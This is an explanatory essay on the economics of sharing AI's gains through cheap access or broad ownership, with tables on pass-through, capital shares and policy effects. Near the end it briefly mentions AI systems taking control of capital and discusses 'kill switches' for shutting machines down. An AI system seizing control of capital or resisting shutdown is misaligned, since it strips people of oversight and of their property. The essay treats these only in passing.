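# Sharing the gains from AI: cheap access to tools or broad ownership

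## What spreading gains by access or by ownership means

Artificial intelligence can make people better off in two ways. They can use it, say to write software faster or to draft a legal letter without paying a lawyer. Or they can own part of something that earns money from it, such as a company that sells AI or the data centres that run it. Many people already do a little of both. A teacher who plans lessons with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, may also have a pension fund that holds shares in Microsoft.

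Proposals to share AI's economic gains tend to rely on either broad access or broad ownership. Broad access means that most people and firms can use AI tools cheaply or for free, without any claim on the provider's profits. Broad ownership means that most people hold a claim on the profits of AI firms or hardware, directly or through a fund. Which approach does more for the public depends largely on who ends up with the money that AI saves or earns.

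### Where a productivity gain goes

A productivity gain can reach customers, workers or owners. Customers gain when prices fall or products improve, and economists measure their gain as consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users minus what they pay for it. Workers gain through pay, and owners gain through profits.

Suppose an AI tool cuts an accounting firm's cost of preparing a company's accounts by $100. Rival firms have the same tool, so competition pushes the price down by $60. The firm adds $25 to staff pay to keep people from leaving, and the owners keep $15. A client willing to pay up to $1,200 used to pay $1,000 and now pays $940, so the client's consumer surplus rises from $200 to $260. If the firm had few rivals, it might cut the price by only $25 and add $15 to staff pay, and the owners would keep $60.

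| | Customers | Workers | Owners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many rivals | $60 | $25 | $15 |
| Few rivals | $25 | $15 | $60 |
| Few rivals, and the tool replaces staff | $60 | −$20 | $60 |

Cheap access spreads the gains that go to customers and workers, because more people can buy the cheaper accounts, use the tool themselves or earn more by working with it. The profits still go to whoever already owned the firm. Giving every citizen an equal stake in the firm would share out those profits. How much that matters depends on pass-through, the part of a gain that reaches workers as pay or customers as lower prices. With many rivals, pass-through is 85% and profits are $15, so ownership matters little. With few rivals, pass-through is 40% and profits are $60, so a policy that spreads only access misses most of the gain.

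(If everyone owned an equal part of every firm and bought the same things, a high price would come back to each buyer as a dividend, and the split would hardly matter. Some people would still go without the product because of its price, so cheap access has a value of its own even then.)

How a firm's gains from AI are divided depends heavily on the markets around it. The Congressional Research Service's *Faster Productivity Growth* describes one way workers can benefit: those who produce more are more profitable to hire, so demand for them grows and their wages rise, provided that firms can sell the extra output. Where firms cannot, the gain goes to customers or owners. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds other factors, namely taxation, collective bargaining and workers' influence over how their employer deploys AI. It also notes that a small company that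 depends on a large one's AI may lose its profit margin because of the licence terms.

The last row of the table allows for a loss. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace compete with it for jobs, so their wages fall along with the price of AI even while total output rises. The pay of workers who help to produce AI grows faster than output. An accountant whom AI can replace therefore benefits from using it but earns less, and may still be worse off overall even with a free subscription.

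Owners' interests can also conflict. In the model of *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), cheaper computing always benefits consumers and always raises the profits of the company that supplies the AI model, but in some cost ranges it lowers the profits of firms that build products on that model. Cheaper computing could therefore help shareholders in the AI supplier and hurt shareholders in the accounting firm. The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton describe a "double harm" in countries that import AI: workers lose jobs, and a foreign monopoly provider takes the surplus through its prices (summarised by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*). Broader ownership of domestic firms would not recover that money.

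### The forms that access and ownership take

The most familiar form of access is the free tier, a version of a product that costs nothing but limits how much a person can use it. Paid versions can be unaffordable in poor countries. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that ChatGPT's standard paid plan cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025. That is $240 a year, about a fifth of average income in a country at the top of the World Bank's low-income band. Governments could subsidise subscriptions, or companies could charge less in poorer countries, though users elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price.

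Open-weight models are another form of access. Their makers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download the model for free and run it. The computing needed to run it still costs money, which is one reason governments also provide public computing. The United States has its National AI Research Resource for academic researchers, Britain has the AI Research Resource, and the European Union has invested in supercomputers through its EuroHPC programme. People need electricity, a decent connection and some skill to use any of this, and Dennis and colleagues warn that the benefits of cheap tools may still go mainly to those who already have all three.

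Ownership can be individual or collective. Under universal basic capital, each person receives income-earning assets such as shares, perhaps with limits on selling them. Under collective ownership, the state holds investments in a sovereign wealth fund and uses the returns for public spending or payments to citizens. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) gives Alaska's fund as an example that pays citizens and Norway's as one that pays for public services.

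Workers can own the company that employs them. In the United States this often happens through an employee stock ownership plan, a trust that holds company shares for employees and usually pays them out when they leave or retire. In a cooperative, the members own the business outright. Huang and Manning's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* cites Mondragon, a federation of worker cooperatives in Spain. In *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, Siddarth suggests AI models owned by the workers of a single sector. These arrangements reach only people inside the firm or sector, so a translator who loses her clients to an AI company gets nothing from the shares its engineers own.

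Some proposals only partly fit the definitions. Huang and Manning describe an AI bond that citizens would buy to finance a country's AI industry. It would pay fixed interest, as an ordinary loan does, plus an "AI dividend". Only the dividend would give the public a stake in how well AI does.

The distinction between access and ownership is also less clear for the self-employed. A freelance designer with a cheap AI subscription is the tool's customer, the worker and the owner of the business, so she keeps whatever the tool saves her. Once other designers buy the same subscription and cut their prices, her clients get those savings instead.

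### Compute allotments and basic income

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested "universal basic compute", which combines access and ownership. Compute means the chips and data centres that run AI, or the processing capacity they supply. TechSpot reported that Altman imagined everyone getting a portion of the processing capacity of a future model, to use, resell or donate to cancer research. "You own like part of the productivity," he said, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*.

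A person who uses an allotment of compute to run an AI assistant has access. Selling the allotment instead provides income from an asset, which looks like ownership, but that income depends on the price of compute, and the seller has no claim on the provider's profits. If the price halves, the seller receives half as much, while the user can do as much as before. A shareholder in the provider could gain or lose from the same fall in price, depending on how much more compute the company sold.

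Universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. People can use it to buy tools or assets, but it provides neither directly. Dennis and colleagues count this flexibility as the advantage of sharing money, since recipients may value cash more than AI services of the same cost because they can spend it on something else. The government of the day sets the payment, whereas a dividend depends on profits. For that reason, Trammell and Ho rank basic income below wealth funds and individual shares by how much control it gives citizens over capital.

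### Redistribution and predistribution

Redistribution uses taxes and benefits to change market incomes after people earn them, while predistribution spreads assets or bargaining power beforehand. The political scientist Jacob Hacker popularized the term "predistribution" in 2011. He defined it as "the way in which the market distributes its rewards in the first place" (quoted in O'Neill 2019, *Power, Predistribution, and Social Justice*). He had in mind union rights, financial regulation and the pay of top executives. He favored this approach partly because he thought that heavy reliance on taxes and transfers provokes a political backlash against them.

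There is some evidence that inequality depends heavily on how incomes are distributed before tax. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Predistribution Solution* cites a comparison by Thomas Blanchet, Lucas Chancel and Amory Gethin of the United States with 26 European countries from 1980 to 2017. Inequality grew much more in the United States, even though it redistributed a larger share of national income to lower-income groups than any European country did. The difference came from incomes before taxes and transfers. Their data could not separate the effects of schooling, health spending and labour law, and the comparison did not test share ownership, so it does not particularly support handing out shares.

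The distinction between ownership and other ways of spreading gains does not match the one between predistribution and redistribution. Huang and Manning count cheap tools and AI training as predistribution alongside wealth funds, because all of them equip people to earn. They allow that even a basic income could qualify if it came early enough for people to invest in tools and skills before AI disrupts their work. O'Neill goes further and argues that the terms can describe the aims or effects of policies but cannot sort policies into types. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and spends the money on shares for every citizen, the tax is redistribution in the year the state collects it, but the dividends people receive twenty years later are ordinary pre-tax market income.

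### Living standards, inequality and a say

People who want to share AI's gains may want higher living standards, less inequality, or a say in how companies and governments run AI. A policy can advance one of these goals without advancing the others. Suppose free AI tools are worth $1,000 a year to a worker earning $20,000, and add $200,000 to the income of an investor earning $1 million. The worker is 5% better off and the investor 20%, so living standards and inequality have both risen. A fund that pays every citizen an equal dividend reduces inequality, but it gives citizens no say if it holds non-voting shares or if its managers never use their votes. Regulation can also give people a say without any ownership.

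The word "democratising" obscures these differences. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found AI companies and commentators using it for four things: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of its profits, and wider influence over decisions about it. Their idea of sharing profits includes taxes and corporate donations, so it is broader than ownership. They mainly argue that the four can conflict. If the public votes to restrict a dangerous system, for example, more public influence means less access. They also describe an AI tool for discovering drugs, which a malicious user could use to find toxins. Few people need to operate the tool, and everyone can benefit from the medicines, so narrow access is sometimes compatible with wide benefits.

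The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal make a similar distinction in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, which lists economic growth, income distribution and decision-making power as three separate challenges out of nine.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Experiments that give an AI tool to some workers and not to others can show whether the work gets faster or better, and for whom, but they show little about how the gains are divided. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) accepts the gains in such studies as credible but denies that they are evidence that workers will receive the surplus. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that these studies do not show what happens to employment once the whole economy has adjusted.

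Surveys can estimate the customers' part of the gains. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a random sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that the average user would need $124.50. Across 115 million users, that comes to a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. By the estimate they use, the four main vendors' consumer revenue was about $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the figure, put the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026.

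This is good evidence that free and cheap chatbots are worth far more to their users than they cost, but weaker evidence that the benefit is broad. Half of the users would have given up the tools for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500. If everyone valued them at the median, the total would be roughly $16 billion, less than a tenth of the estimate. The answers are also hypothetical, and the study does not measure producers' gains, so it cannot give the full three-way split. The low prices may not last either. Dennis and colleagues thought in 2025 that AI companies might be holding prices down to win users, in which case investors are paying for part of the surplus.

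Records of pay, prices and company accounts measure more directly how the gains are split. But firms that adopt AI early may differ from the rest in other ways, and might have grown faster anyway. Natural experiments, which compare similar groups that a law or event treated differently, partly avoid this problem. For access, earlier digital platforms are a useful precedent, since they gave billions of people free services while few people owned them. For ownership, the precedents are wealth funds, share giveaways and employee-owned companies, some of them decades old. These can show what people received and whether they kept it, although the money came from oil or ordinary business rather than AI.

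There is no data on transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically essential task without human labour. Researchers can study it only with models, and the results depend heavily on what they assume about how easily machines replace people and who owns the machines at the start.

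## What economic models predict

In most economic models of AI, the case for broad ownership depends on whether production still needs people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares futures that differ in this respect. The paper specifies the technology but leaves markets and preferences mostly open, so its model can show which inputs earn the income but not how much money anyone ends up with.

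### People, machines and software

Output in the model is Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital (including buildings, equipment, compute and robots), H is human cognitive work, and AI is software. G combines the cognitive work of people and software into one total, and F combines that total with physical capital. Neither of F's two inputs is much use alone, because a machine needs a person or a program to operate it, and a program needs a machine to run on.

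Two inputs are complements when each is of little use without the other. A delivery firm with a thousand vans and ten drivers gains nothing from another van but will pay a great deal for another driver, so most of the income goes to the scarce input. Two inputs are substitutes when one can do the other's job. If the vans could drive themselves, the firm could expand without drivers, and a driver could earn no more than the self-driving system costs.

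Whether human work and AI software are complements or substitutes depends on what AI can do. One formula Growiec and colleagues suggest for G is (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω). The two are complements when ω is below zero and substitutes when it is between zero and one. The table shows the effect on income when β is one half and human work is fixed at 1.

| Amount of AI software | Total thinking if complements (ω = −1) | Part of its income paid to people | Total thinking if substitutes (ω = 1) | Part of its income paid to people |
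| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 1.80 | 90% | 5 | 10% |
| 99 | 1.98 | 99% | 50 | 1% |

If software and human labor are complements, 99 times as much software does not quite double total output, because people can only use so much of it. Workers receive nearly all the income. If software can substitute for labor, output grows fiftyfold and nearly all the income goes to the software's owners.

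### Where the income goes as automation spreads

If AI remains a tool, human work and software are complements everywhere. Software's share of income falls toward zero, because software becomes so plentiful that nobody pays much for more of it. Physical capital settles at a stable share, and the rest goes to human work.

Under partial automation, AI does some essential tasks by itself, and workers move into the tasks that still need a person. Output rises much further than it would with tools alone, but the human tasks still limit it. As everything else gets cheaper, people spend a growing part of their money on the human tasks, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. As with tools, the shares of income going to physical capital and human work end up stable, while software's share ends up close to zero.

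Under full automation, software can substitute for human work in every essential task, and labour's share of income tends to zero. Software's share also tends to zero, because AI firms can copy a program onto whatever hardware exists. Hardware becomes the scarce input, so physical capital's share tends to one.

All of these are end points, and the model does not predict when they will be reached. Before then, software's share may rise for a period that could easily last someone's whole working life, and inequality may rise with it because so few people own AI companies.

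As long as people remain essential to production, cheap access to AI can be enough to give most people a share of growth, because it raises what workers produce and labour keeps its share of the larger output. But workers whose own tasks AI takes over can still lose heavily, even if labour's overall share is stable. Data on AI in use are needed to establish whether pay has actually risen with productivity. Once AI can do every essential task, access no longer provides an income, because everyone can run the same software and nobody needs to hire someone else to run it. A household's income then depends on how much capital it owns.

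### Two households

Suppose two households earn equal wages, but one owns 10% of the capital and the other 90%. Total output is 1, and capital's share is 40%. (Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts the historical range in rich countries at 20% to 40%.) If AI then doubles output and raises capital's share to 90%, the poorer household's income falls from 0.34 (0.30 from wages and 0.04 from capital) to 0.28 (0.10 from wages and 0.18 from capital).

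| | Pay for work | Income from capital | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI, owning 10% of capital | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| After AI, owning 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| After AI, owning 30% | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The economy has doubled, but the poorer household's income has fallen by almost a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.28, while the richer household's has risen from 0.66 to 1.72. If the poorer household owned 30% of the capital, its income would instead nearly double to 0.64, and the richer household's would still more than double to 1.36. The poorer household would need about 13% of the capital to keep its income at 0.34.

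### What each policy changes

Growiec and colleagues use their model to examine how each of the main proposals would affect inequality in ownership and income in the long run.

| Policy | Inequality in ownership | Inequality in income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including compute, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build compute and robots, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
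| Tax on energy or land, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Lower, but less surely |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Lower, but less surely |
| Tax on the use of AI software, paid out as a basic income | Unchanged | Unchanged |

These entries are the same for partial and full automation. The tax on AI software has no effect in the long run because software's share of income tends to zero. In the short run, it may reduce inequality more than a capital tax, since ownership of AI is even more concentrated than ownership of capital.

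Universal basic capital is the only policy here that changes ownership, but a tax can produce the same incomes. In the two-household example, the state could leave the capital split at 10/90, tax half of all capital income and pay out the proceeds equally. The poorer household would again get 0.64. Growiec and colleagues speculate that the tax would be harder to sustain, because owners could hide income, move capital abroad or lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than profits. A basic income fixed in money terms would also shrink relative to a growing economy unless the government indexed it, while a stake in the capital stock grows automatically.

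They also say that the effect of basic capital on inequality would collapse if people could sell their own or accumulate other people's. A share that its holder can never sell is close to a right to a yearly payment, so the legal difference between owning capital and receiving a basic income may be smaller than the names suggest.

### Relative incomes and living standards

The table covers only relative inequality, and the model does not measure living standards. In the two-household example, the poorer household loses because output only doubles. If output rose by a factor of 2.43 or more, with the same 90% capital share and no redistribution, that household would be at least as well off as before, though much further behind its neighbour. Someone who cares about poverty could reasonably conclude that ownership matters little if they expect very fast growth, but should conclude that it matters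 a lot if they expect moderate growth and rapid displacement.

The loss in the two-household example also appears in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, a 2026 paper whose model covers a whole distribution of wealth and skill. In one case, where productivity growth is the main driver, automation raises total consumption and even the total wage bill, yet low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than they would without it. Their pay is exposed to automation, and they have almost no income from assets to make up for it.

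Growiec and colleagues also state that paying everyone the same lump sum is by itself neutral for inequality, a mistake that matters for basic income. The claim holds for the raw variance of incomes, which depends only on the gaps between them, but not for the measure they define, which is income divided by its average. For example, incomes of 20 and 180 are 0.2 and 1.8 times their average. Adding 100 to each makes them 120 and 280, or 0.6 and 1.4 times the new average. They concede that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), would be "slightly affected", but in this example it halves, from 0.4 to 0.2.

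A basic income has to be funded, but even a flat tax would let it reduce relative inequality. A 50% tax on incomes of 20 and 180 raises 100, and paying 50 back to each person leaves them with 60 and 140, which are again 0.6 and 1.4 times the average. A tax aimed at the rich would reduce relative inequality more.

### Owning compute and owning software

In this model, someone who wants a lasting income after full automation should own chips and robots. Shares in a company whose only asset is a clever program would be a poor substitute, and free software would be an even worse one, because software's share of income tends to zero.

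This result depends on assumptions about competition that Growiec and colleagues leave open. They suppose that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A company with a model that nobody else can match could earn more than that by charging hardware owners most of what the model lets them earn.

In the paper's formula, capital's share approaches one only if the total amount of thinking keeps growing faster than the stock of machines. But the paper also assumes that machines, thinking and output all grow at the same rate in the long run. Taken literally, that assumption would hold capital's share constant somewhere below one, and after full automation the owners of software would keep the rest indefinitely.

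Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, attributes lasting profit to AI software rather than chips. Anyone can rent similar chips, so competition drives down earnings from them, whereas the trained model and the brand are hard to copy, and the company can keep the model behind a paid interface. The simulation assumes that the owner of the AI collects an economic rent of about 13% of national output every year. Wossnig bases this figure loosely on estimates of how far US firms in general price above cost, which economists dispute, and notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money at the time. The simulation can therefore show what would follow if software kept its pricing power, but it isn't evidence that this will happen.

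Chips also wear out or become outdated. In Wossnig's model, AI hardware loses 18% of its value a year, compared with 5% for robots. If $100 worth of chips earns $25 a year and loses $18 in value, its owner can spend only $7 without reducing the value of the chips. An owner who spends all the income each year will have chips worth about $14 after ten years. Capital's share of income can therefore look very large even when households can sustainably spend only a modest part of it, and a gift of hardware will last only if someone reinvests some of the income.

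Whether software or hardware earns most of the income from AI will probably depend on how many firms can make good models. If several can, or if one publishes a comparable model for free, software will be cheap and hardware will earn most of the income. If only one can, software will probably be expensive and earn most of it. A fund that holds both shares in an AI developer and a claim on data centres does not have to guess which will happen.

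### Shares as insurance

Nobody knows how much AI will change the economy, and some economists see this uncertainty as the best reason to spread ownership early. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, describe public funds and universal basic capital as insurance. Returns on shares probably rise if AI transforms the economy, just as wages and the taxes on them fall. If AI stalls, the shares pay modest returns, but people still have their wages.

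In the two-household example, suppose the poorer household receives an extra 20% of the capital. Without the AI boom, it earns 0.08 from that stake and 0.30 from work. With the boom, its income from work falls to 0.10, but the stake pays 0.36. The household's total income after the boom would be 0.64 with the shares, compared with 0.36 if it had received a fixed cash payment of 0.08 instead.

The government needs insurance as well, because a state that relies on taxing wages would run short of money at the same time as its citizens. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a tax on labour can raise at most a fraction (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)) of output, where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to take-home pay. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when capital's share is 40%, and less than 10% when capital's share is 90%.

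However, Korinek and Lockwood make the insurance argument only in words. Their formal model of taxes contains no uncertainty, and it supports a tax on consumption. A constant consumption tax works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off levy on existing wealth. At a rate of 25%, someone with $100 to spend can buy $80 worth of goods, whether the money came from a job or an inheritance. The tax gives people no reason to save less, because it falls equally on spending now and spending later. A tax on income from capital does discourage saving, and in their model the government can always replace it without making anyone worse off. In an economy with no labour, a high enough consumption tax, with the revenue divided equally, brings everyone's consumption close to equal without giving anyone shares.

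In the formal model, taxes can distribute most of the gains, and shares have a role because evasion and administrative limits constrain consumption taxes in practice. A consumption tax can also provide the same insurance as shares, because its revenue rises in a boom, as long as the government maintains the rate and keeps paying out the money. The advantage of shares is that the payment rises without a new law.

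Shares can also fail as insurance. A fund that pays a high price for AI companies will lose money if AI disappoints, but that loss is tolerable, like the premium on an ordinary household policy. A fund that holds today's large companies may also miss the ones that do well later, which is worse because the fund would then fail to pay out in the future it was meant to cover.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider a later stage in which AI systems use most output for purposes other than human consumption. Taxing consumption would then raise little revenue, so they would tax AI capital directly, at a yearly rate equal to the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4%. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, doubts that taxation would mean much if people no longer controlled AI. If people did control it, he would worry less than they do about taxing capital,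 because losing some investment would matter little in a world of abundance and taxing the winners may help people accept the economic system as legitimate. He is also sceptical of a large basic income and would rather use the money to subsidise work, including work that people find meaningful but nobody pays for today.

### Whether wealth would keep concentrating

Handing out capital once might not be enough, because wealth could concentrate again. In a December 2025 essay, the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel start from Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates over time because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. When workers are scarce, each additional machine is worth less than the last (a third hammer does little for someone with two hands), so accumulating capital lowers its return and raises wages. They cite a review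 of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Full automation would remove this limit on concentration, because robots could operate the additional machines.

An automated economy would start out very unequal. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About 42% of Americans own no shares. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house in Kansas City, for example, contributes nothing to an automated economy. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

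In practice, returns would differ. Young companies often grow fastest while they are still private, when small investors mostly cannot buy into them. Private companies now hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. This is an important limit on any plan that hands out ordinary listed shares. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to combine imported machinery with cheap labour.

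Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive global tax on capital, or at least on capital income, would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be global because robot factories could operate in any country. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) disputes both steps of their argument, that labour's share of income will go to zero and that such a tax is then the only remedy.

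Most of the theory supports the first step. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up to the essay, points out that labour's share falls toward zero in every standard model once automation goes far enough. If machines can do everything that people can and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect most of the income. But customers may want a human being, in which case no machine can do the job, however capable it is. Korinek and Lockwood allow for this. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* sees a future for people who make things that communities can form around, but grants that this might be wishful thinking. If enough spending went to such work, the economy would look more like a partly automated one, and labour would keep a share. But nobody knows how much people would spend on it, and a few popular entertainers could take most of the money.

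The second step is weaker, because Trammell and Patel themselves mention other measures, such as letting small savers pool their money to earn the same returns as large investors, making fast-growing firms list their shares sooner, and requiring the rich to spend a minimum each year. In a note added later, they agree that the flat consumption tax Korinek and Lockwood favour would share out income efficiently, but say it would still leave capital in very few hands. Their case for a progressive tax therefore depends partly on the aim of spreading power as well as income.

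In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that key assumptions in debates like this one often go unstated. All the models here assume that property rights survive. Growiec and colleagues state this assumption openly and say that redistribution policies would be irrelevant if AI systems took control of the capital.

### Funding a basic income from AI profits

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how productive AI must become before the public's share of AI profits could fund a basic income without new taxes or jobs. Nayebi assumes a payment of $12,000 a year to each American adult, which totals about 11% of GDP. He also assumes that the public gets 14.5% of the profits, roughly the effective US corporate tax rate, and that running costs use up 60% of gross income. Under these assumptions, AI would need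 to be five to six times as productive as existing automation. Raising the public share to a third would roughly halve that threshold, while increases beyond 50% would lower it less and less.

The main result fails an arithmetic check. In this model, the payment as a fraction of GDP equals the public share, times the fraction left after costs, times capital's share of income. The first two multiply to 14.5% × 40% = 5.8%, so for the payment to reach 11% of GDP, capital would have to receive 190% of all income, which is impossible. Nayebi's formula does not rule this out because it holds the ratio of capital to output fixed while capital's share rises without limit as AI improves.

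If the public received a third of profits, capital would need to earn about 83% of national income, which is conceivable only near full automation. If capital earned 40% of national income, the public would need to receive 69% of profits. Better AI therefore cannot make up for a small public stake, which is nearly the opposite of the paper's conclusion. A basic income of this size needs either a very large public stake or an economy in which capital earns almost all income.

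Nayebi's finding about competition is more robust. A basic income is easier to fund when a few dominant AI firms make large profits. A government that relies on those profits therefore has a financial reason to tolerate weak competition, which makes access expensive.

### Paying citizens now or building a public fund

A state that collects some of the profits can pay them out immediately or invest them. Wossnig's simulation models both options for a country that imports its AI, such as Britain. In the simulation, the foreign owner takes its profit out of the country as a licence fee, which ordinary corporate tax barely reduces, and uses it to buy up the country's capital.

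| | State's net worth, as a multiple of annual output | Gini coefficient for household wealth | Foreign-owned part of the capital stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax on the AI profit | 0.9 | 0.544 | 69% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue, kept by the state | 2.8 | 0.535 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee, paid out to citizens | 0.9 | 0.506 | 40% |

Saving the tax revenue builds a large public fund but barely changes inequality between households, while paying it out reduces inequality somewhat more and leaves the state no richer. The comparison is imperfect because the two policies also use different kinds of tax, though the taxes raise similar amounts (3.7% and 4.0% of output). The Gini coefficient also counts only what households own themselves. If it included each citizen's equal claim on the public fund, the country that saved would look more equal. The foreign-ownership figures are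 at the high end because, in this version of the model, the foreign owner can spend its profit only on the country's assets, not on its goods.

In an earlier version of the simulation, with a single kind of automation, Wossnig compares taxes on income with taxes on wealth. A 30% income tax that pays for a basic income lowers the Gini coefficient for wealth only from 0.63 to 0.58. A 2% yearly wealth tax, which transfers shares to the state, lowers it to about 0.15. Part of that drop comes from the simplifying assumptions that the state receives the shares at book value and that the transfer doesn't affect their price.

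In another of Wossnig's simulations, public ownership alone did not keep the government solvent. A citizens' fund passed the state's dividends on to everyone, while the government promised a basic income but taxed incomes at only 15%. It borrowed to cover the shortfall, interest compounded, and it ended deep in debt.

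## Arguments about control and security

Two schemes can pay people the same income but differ in how easily someone could take it away and how much influence the recipients have over AI companies. Economic models mostly omit these differences because they assume that governments keep their promises and property rights remain in force.

### How much control each scheme gives

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control citizens get over the capital that produces their income. The table follows their order, from least control to most.

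| Scheme | What citizens control | What has to continue for them to be paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The owners' willingness to give |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms | Taxes and payments by the state |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, in a state that is also a shareholder | Payments by the state from the fund |
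| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with any votes attached | Dividends, and courts that protect property |
| Capital with a "kill switch" | Machines that each owner can direct, shut down or destroy | The owner's ability to use the switch |

Trammell and Ho admit that kill switches may sound cartoonish and that devices for destroying important infrastructure could be very dangerous. They use the example to show what direct control would mean. People whose labour nobody needs cannot strike, but they could switch off machines. The owners would still have to organise, because using one switch would have about as little effect as one worker going on strike.

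Funds and individual shares have an advantage over taxes when companies can move, because a government can tax only the firms that do business in its territory, while a shareholder receives dividends wherever the company goes. The ranking is not strict, though. A democratic government that uses its fund's votes aggressively may give citizens more influence than millions of separate shareholdings would, especially if those shares carry no votes.

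### Why give people assets instead of cash

People who want control over capital could buy it with a basic income. Some would choose voting shares or a family farm, and others would spend the money and trust that the next payment will arrive. Cash leaves that choice to them and is the natural default unless there is a reason to override it.

Trammell and Ho offer three such reasons. The first is behavioural bias, since people used to living on wages may save too little or invest badly. The second is an externality, meaning an effect on people outside the transaction. If a few people own most of the machines, perhaps including armies of self-replicating drones, they could threaten everyone else's political freedom. Someone who buys shares helps to prevent this but pays the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, so people would buy too few. The third is economies of scale, since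 a large fund can invest in private companies that small savers cannot.

These reasons support different policies. Worries about bias justify limits on selling shares, but they could equally justify a basic income that people cannot borrow against. The externality argument requires spreading control, so non-voting shares would not help much. Economies of scale favour a public fund over individual accounts.

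### Whether payments would last without workers

Governments today need their citizens to work. Taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in Britain, according to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* A state that relies on these taxes gains when its people are healthy and educated, and workers can strike if it ignores them. Trammell and Ho suggest that this partly explains why democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, when cities and literacy made it easier to organise. Neither the state's need for tax revenue nor the threat of strikes would protect a basic income paid out of AI profits.

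Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how the payments might end. European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries largely to prevent unrest, and owners of AI and robots would have less unrest to fear, partly because surveillance would help them control it. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China buy facial-recognition technology after protests, and that it succeeds in suppressing them. Owners could also withdraw from the market. A family with a car factory might convert it to make robots that grow the family's food and run its household, which would leave no sales, wages or profits to tax. Carvalho presents all this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

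Oil states are the usual precedent. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments do not depend on their work. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had a similar resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were poor autocracies in the 1970s. By 2010 child mortality had fallen from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on welfare when they see a threat to their power. A state that lives on rents can therefore treat its people well, but an autocrat who does so out of fear may stop once the threat passes.

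In reply to this worry, Trammell and Ho argue that rich countries already make large payments to people whose labour has little market value, above all the elderly. They add that these payments don't rely on the goodwill of individual taxpayers, because each taxpayer's taxes help fund the courts that punish others for cheating.

The record of pensions is good evidence that people can keep public support without earning it. But most voters today either work or expect to be old one day, so the majority that pays for pensions also benefits from them. After full automation, a small group of owners would pay for everyone else and never expect to need the money themselves. The majority could still outvote the owners if elections continued to decide policy. The main disagreement is over whether elections would continue to do so, and the record of pensions cannot settle it because every democracy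 so far has relied on its citizens' labour.

Dorrell raises a milder risk, that a government funded by AI companies might remain democratic but listen to them more.

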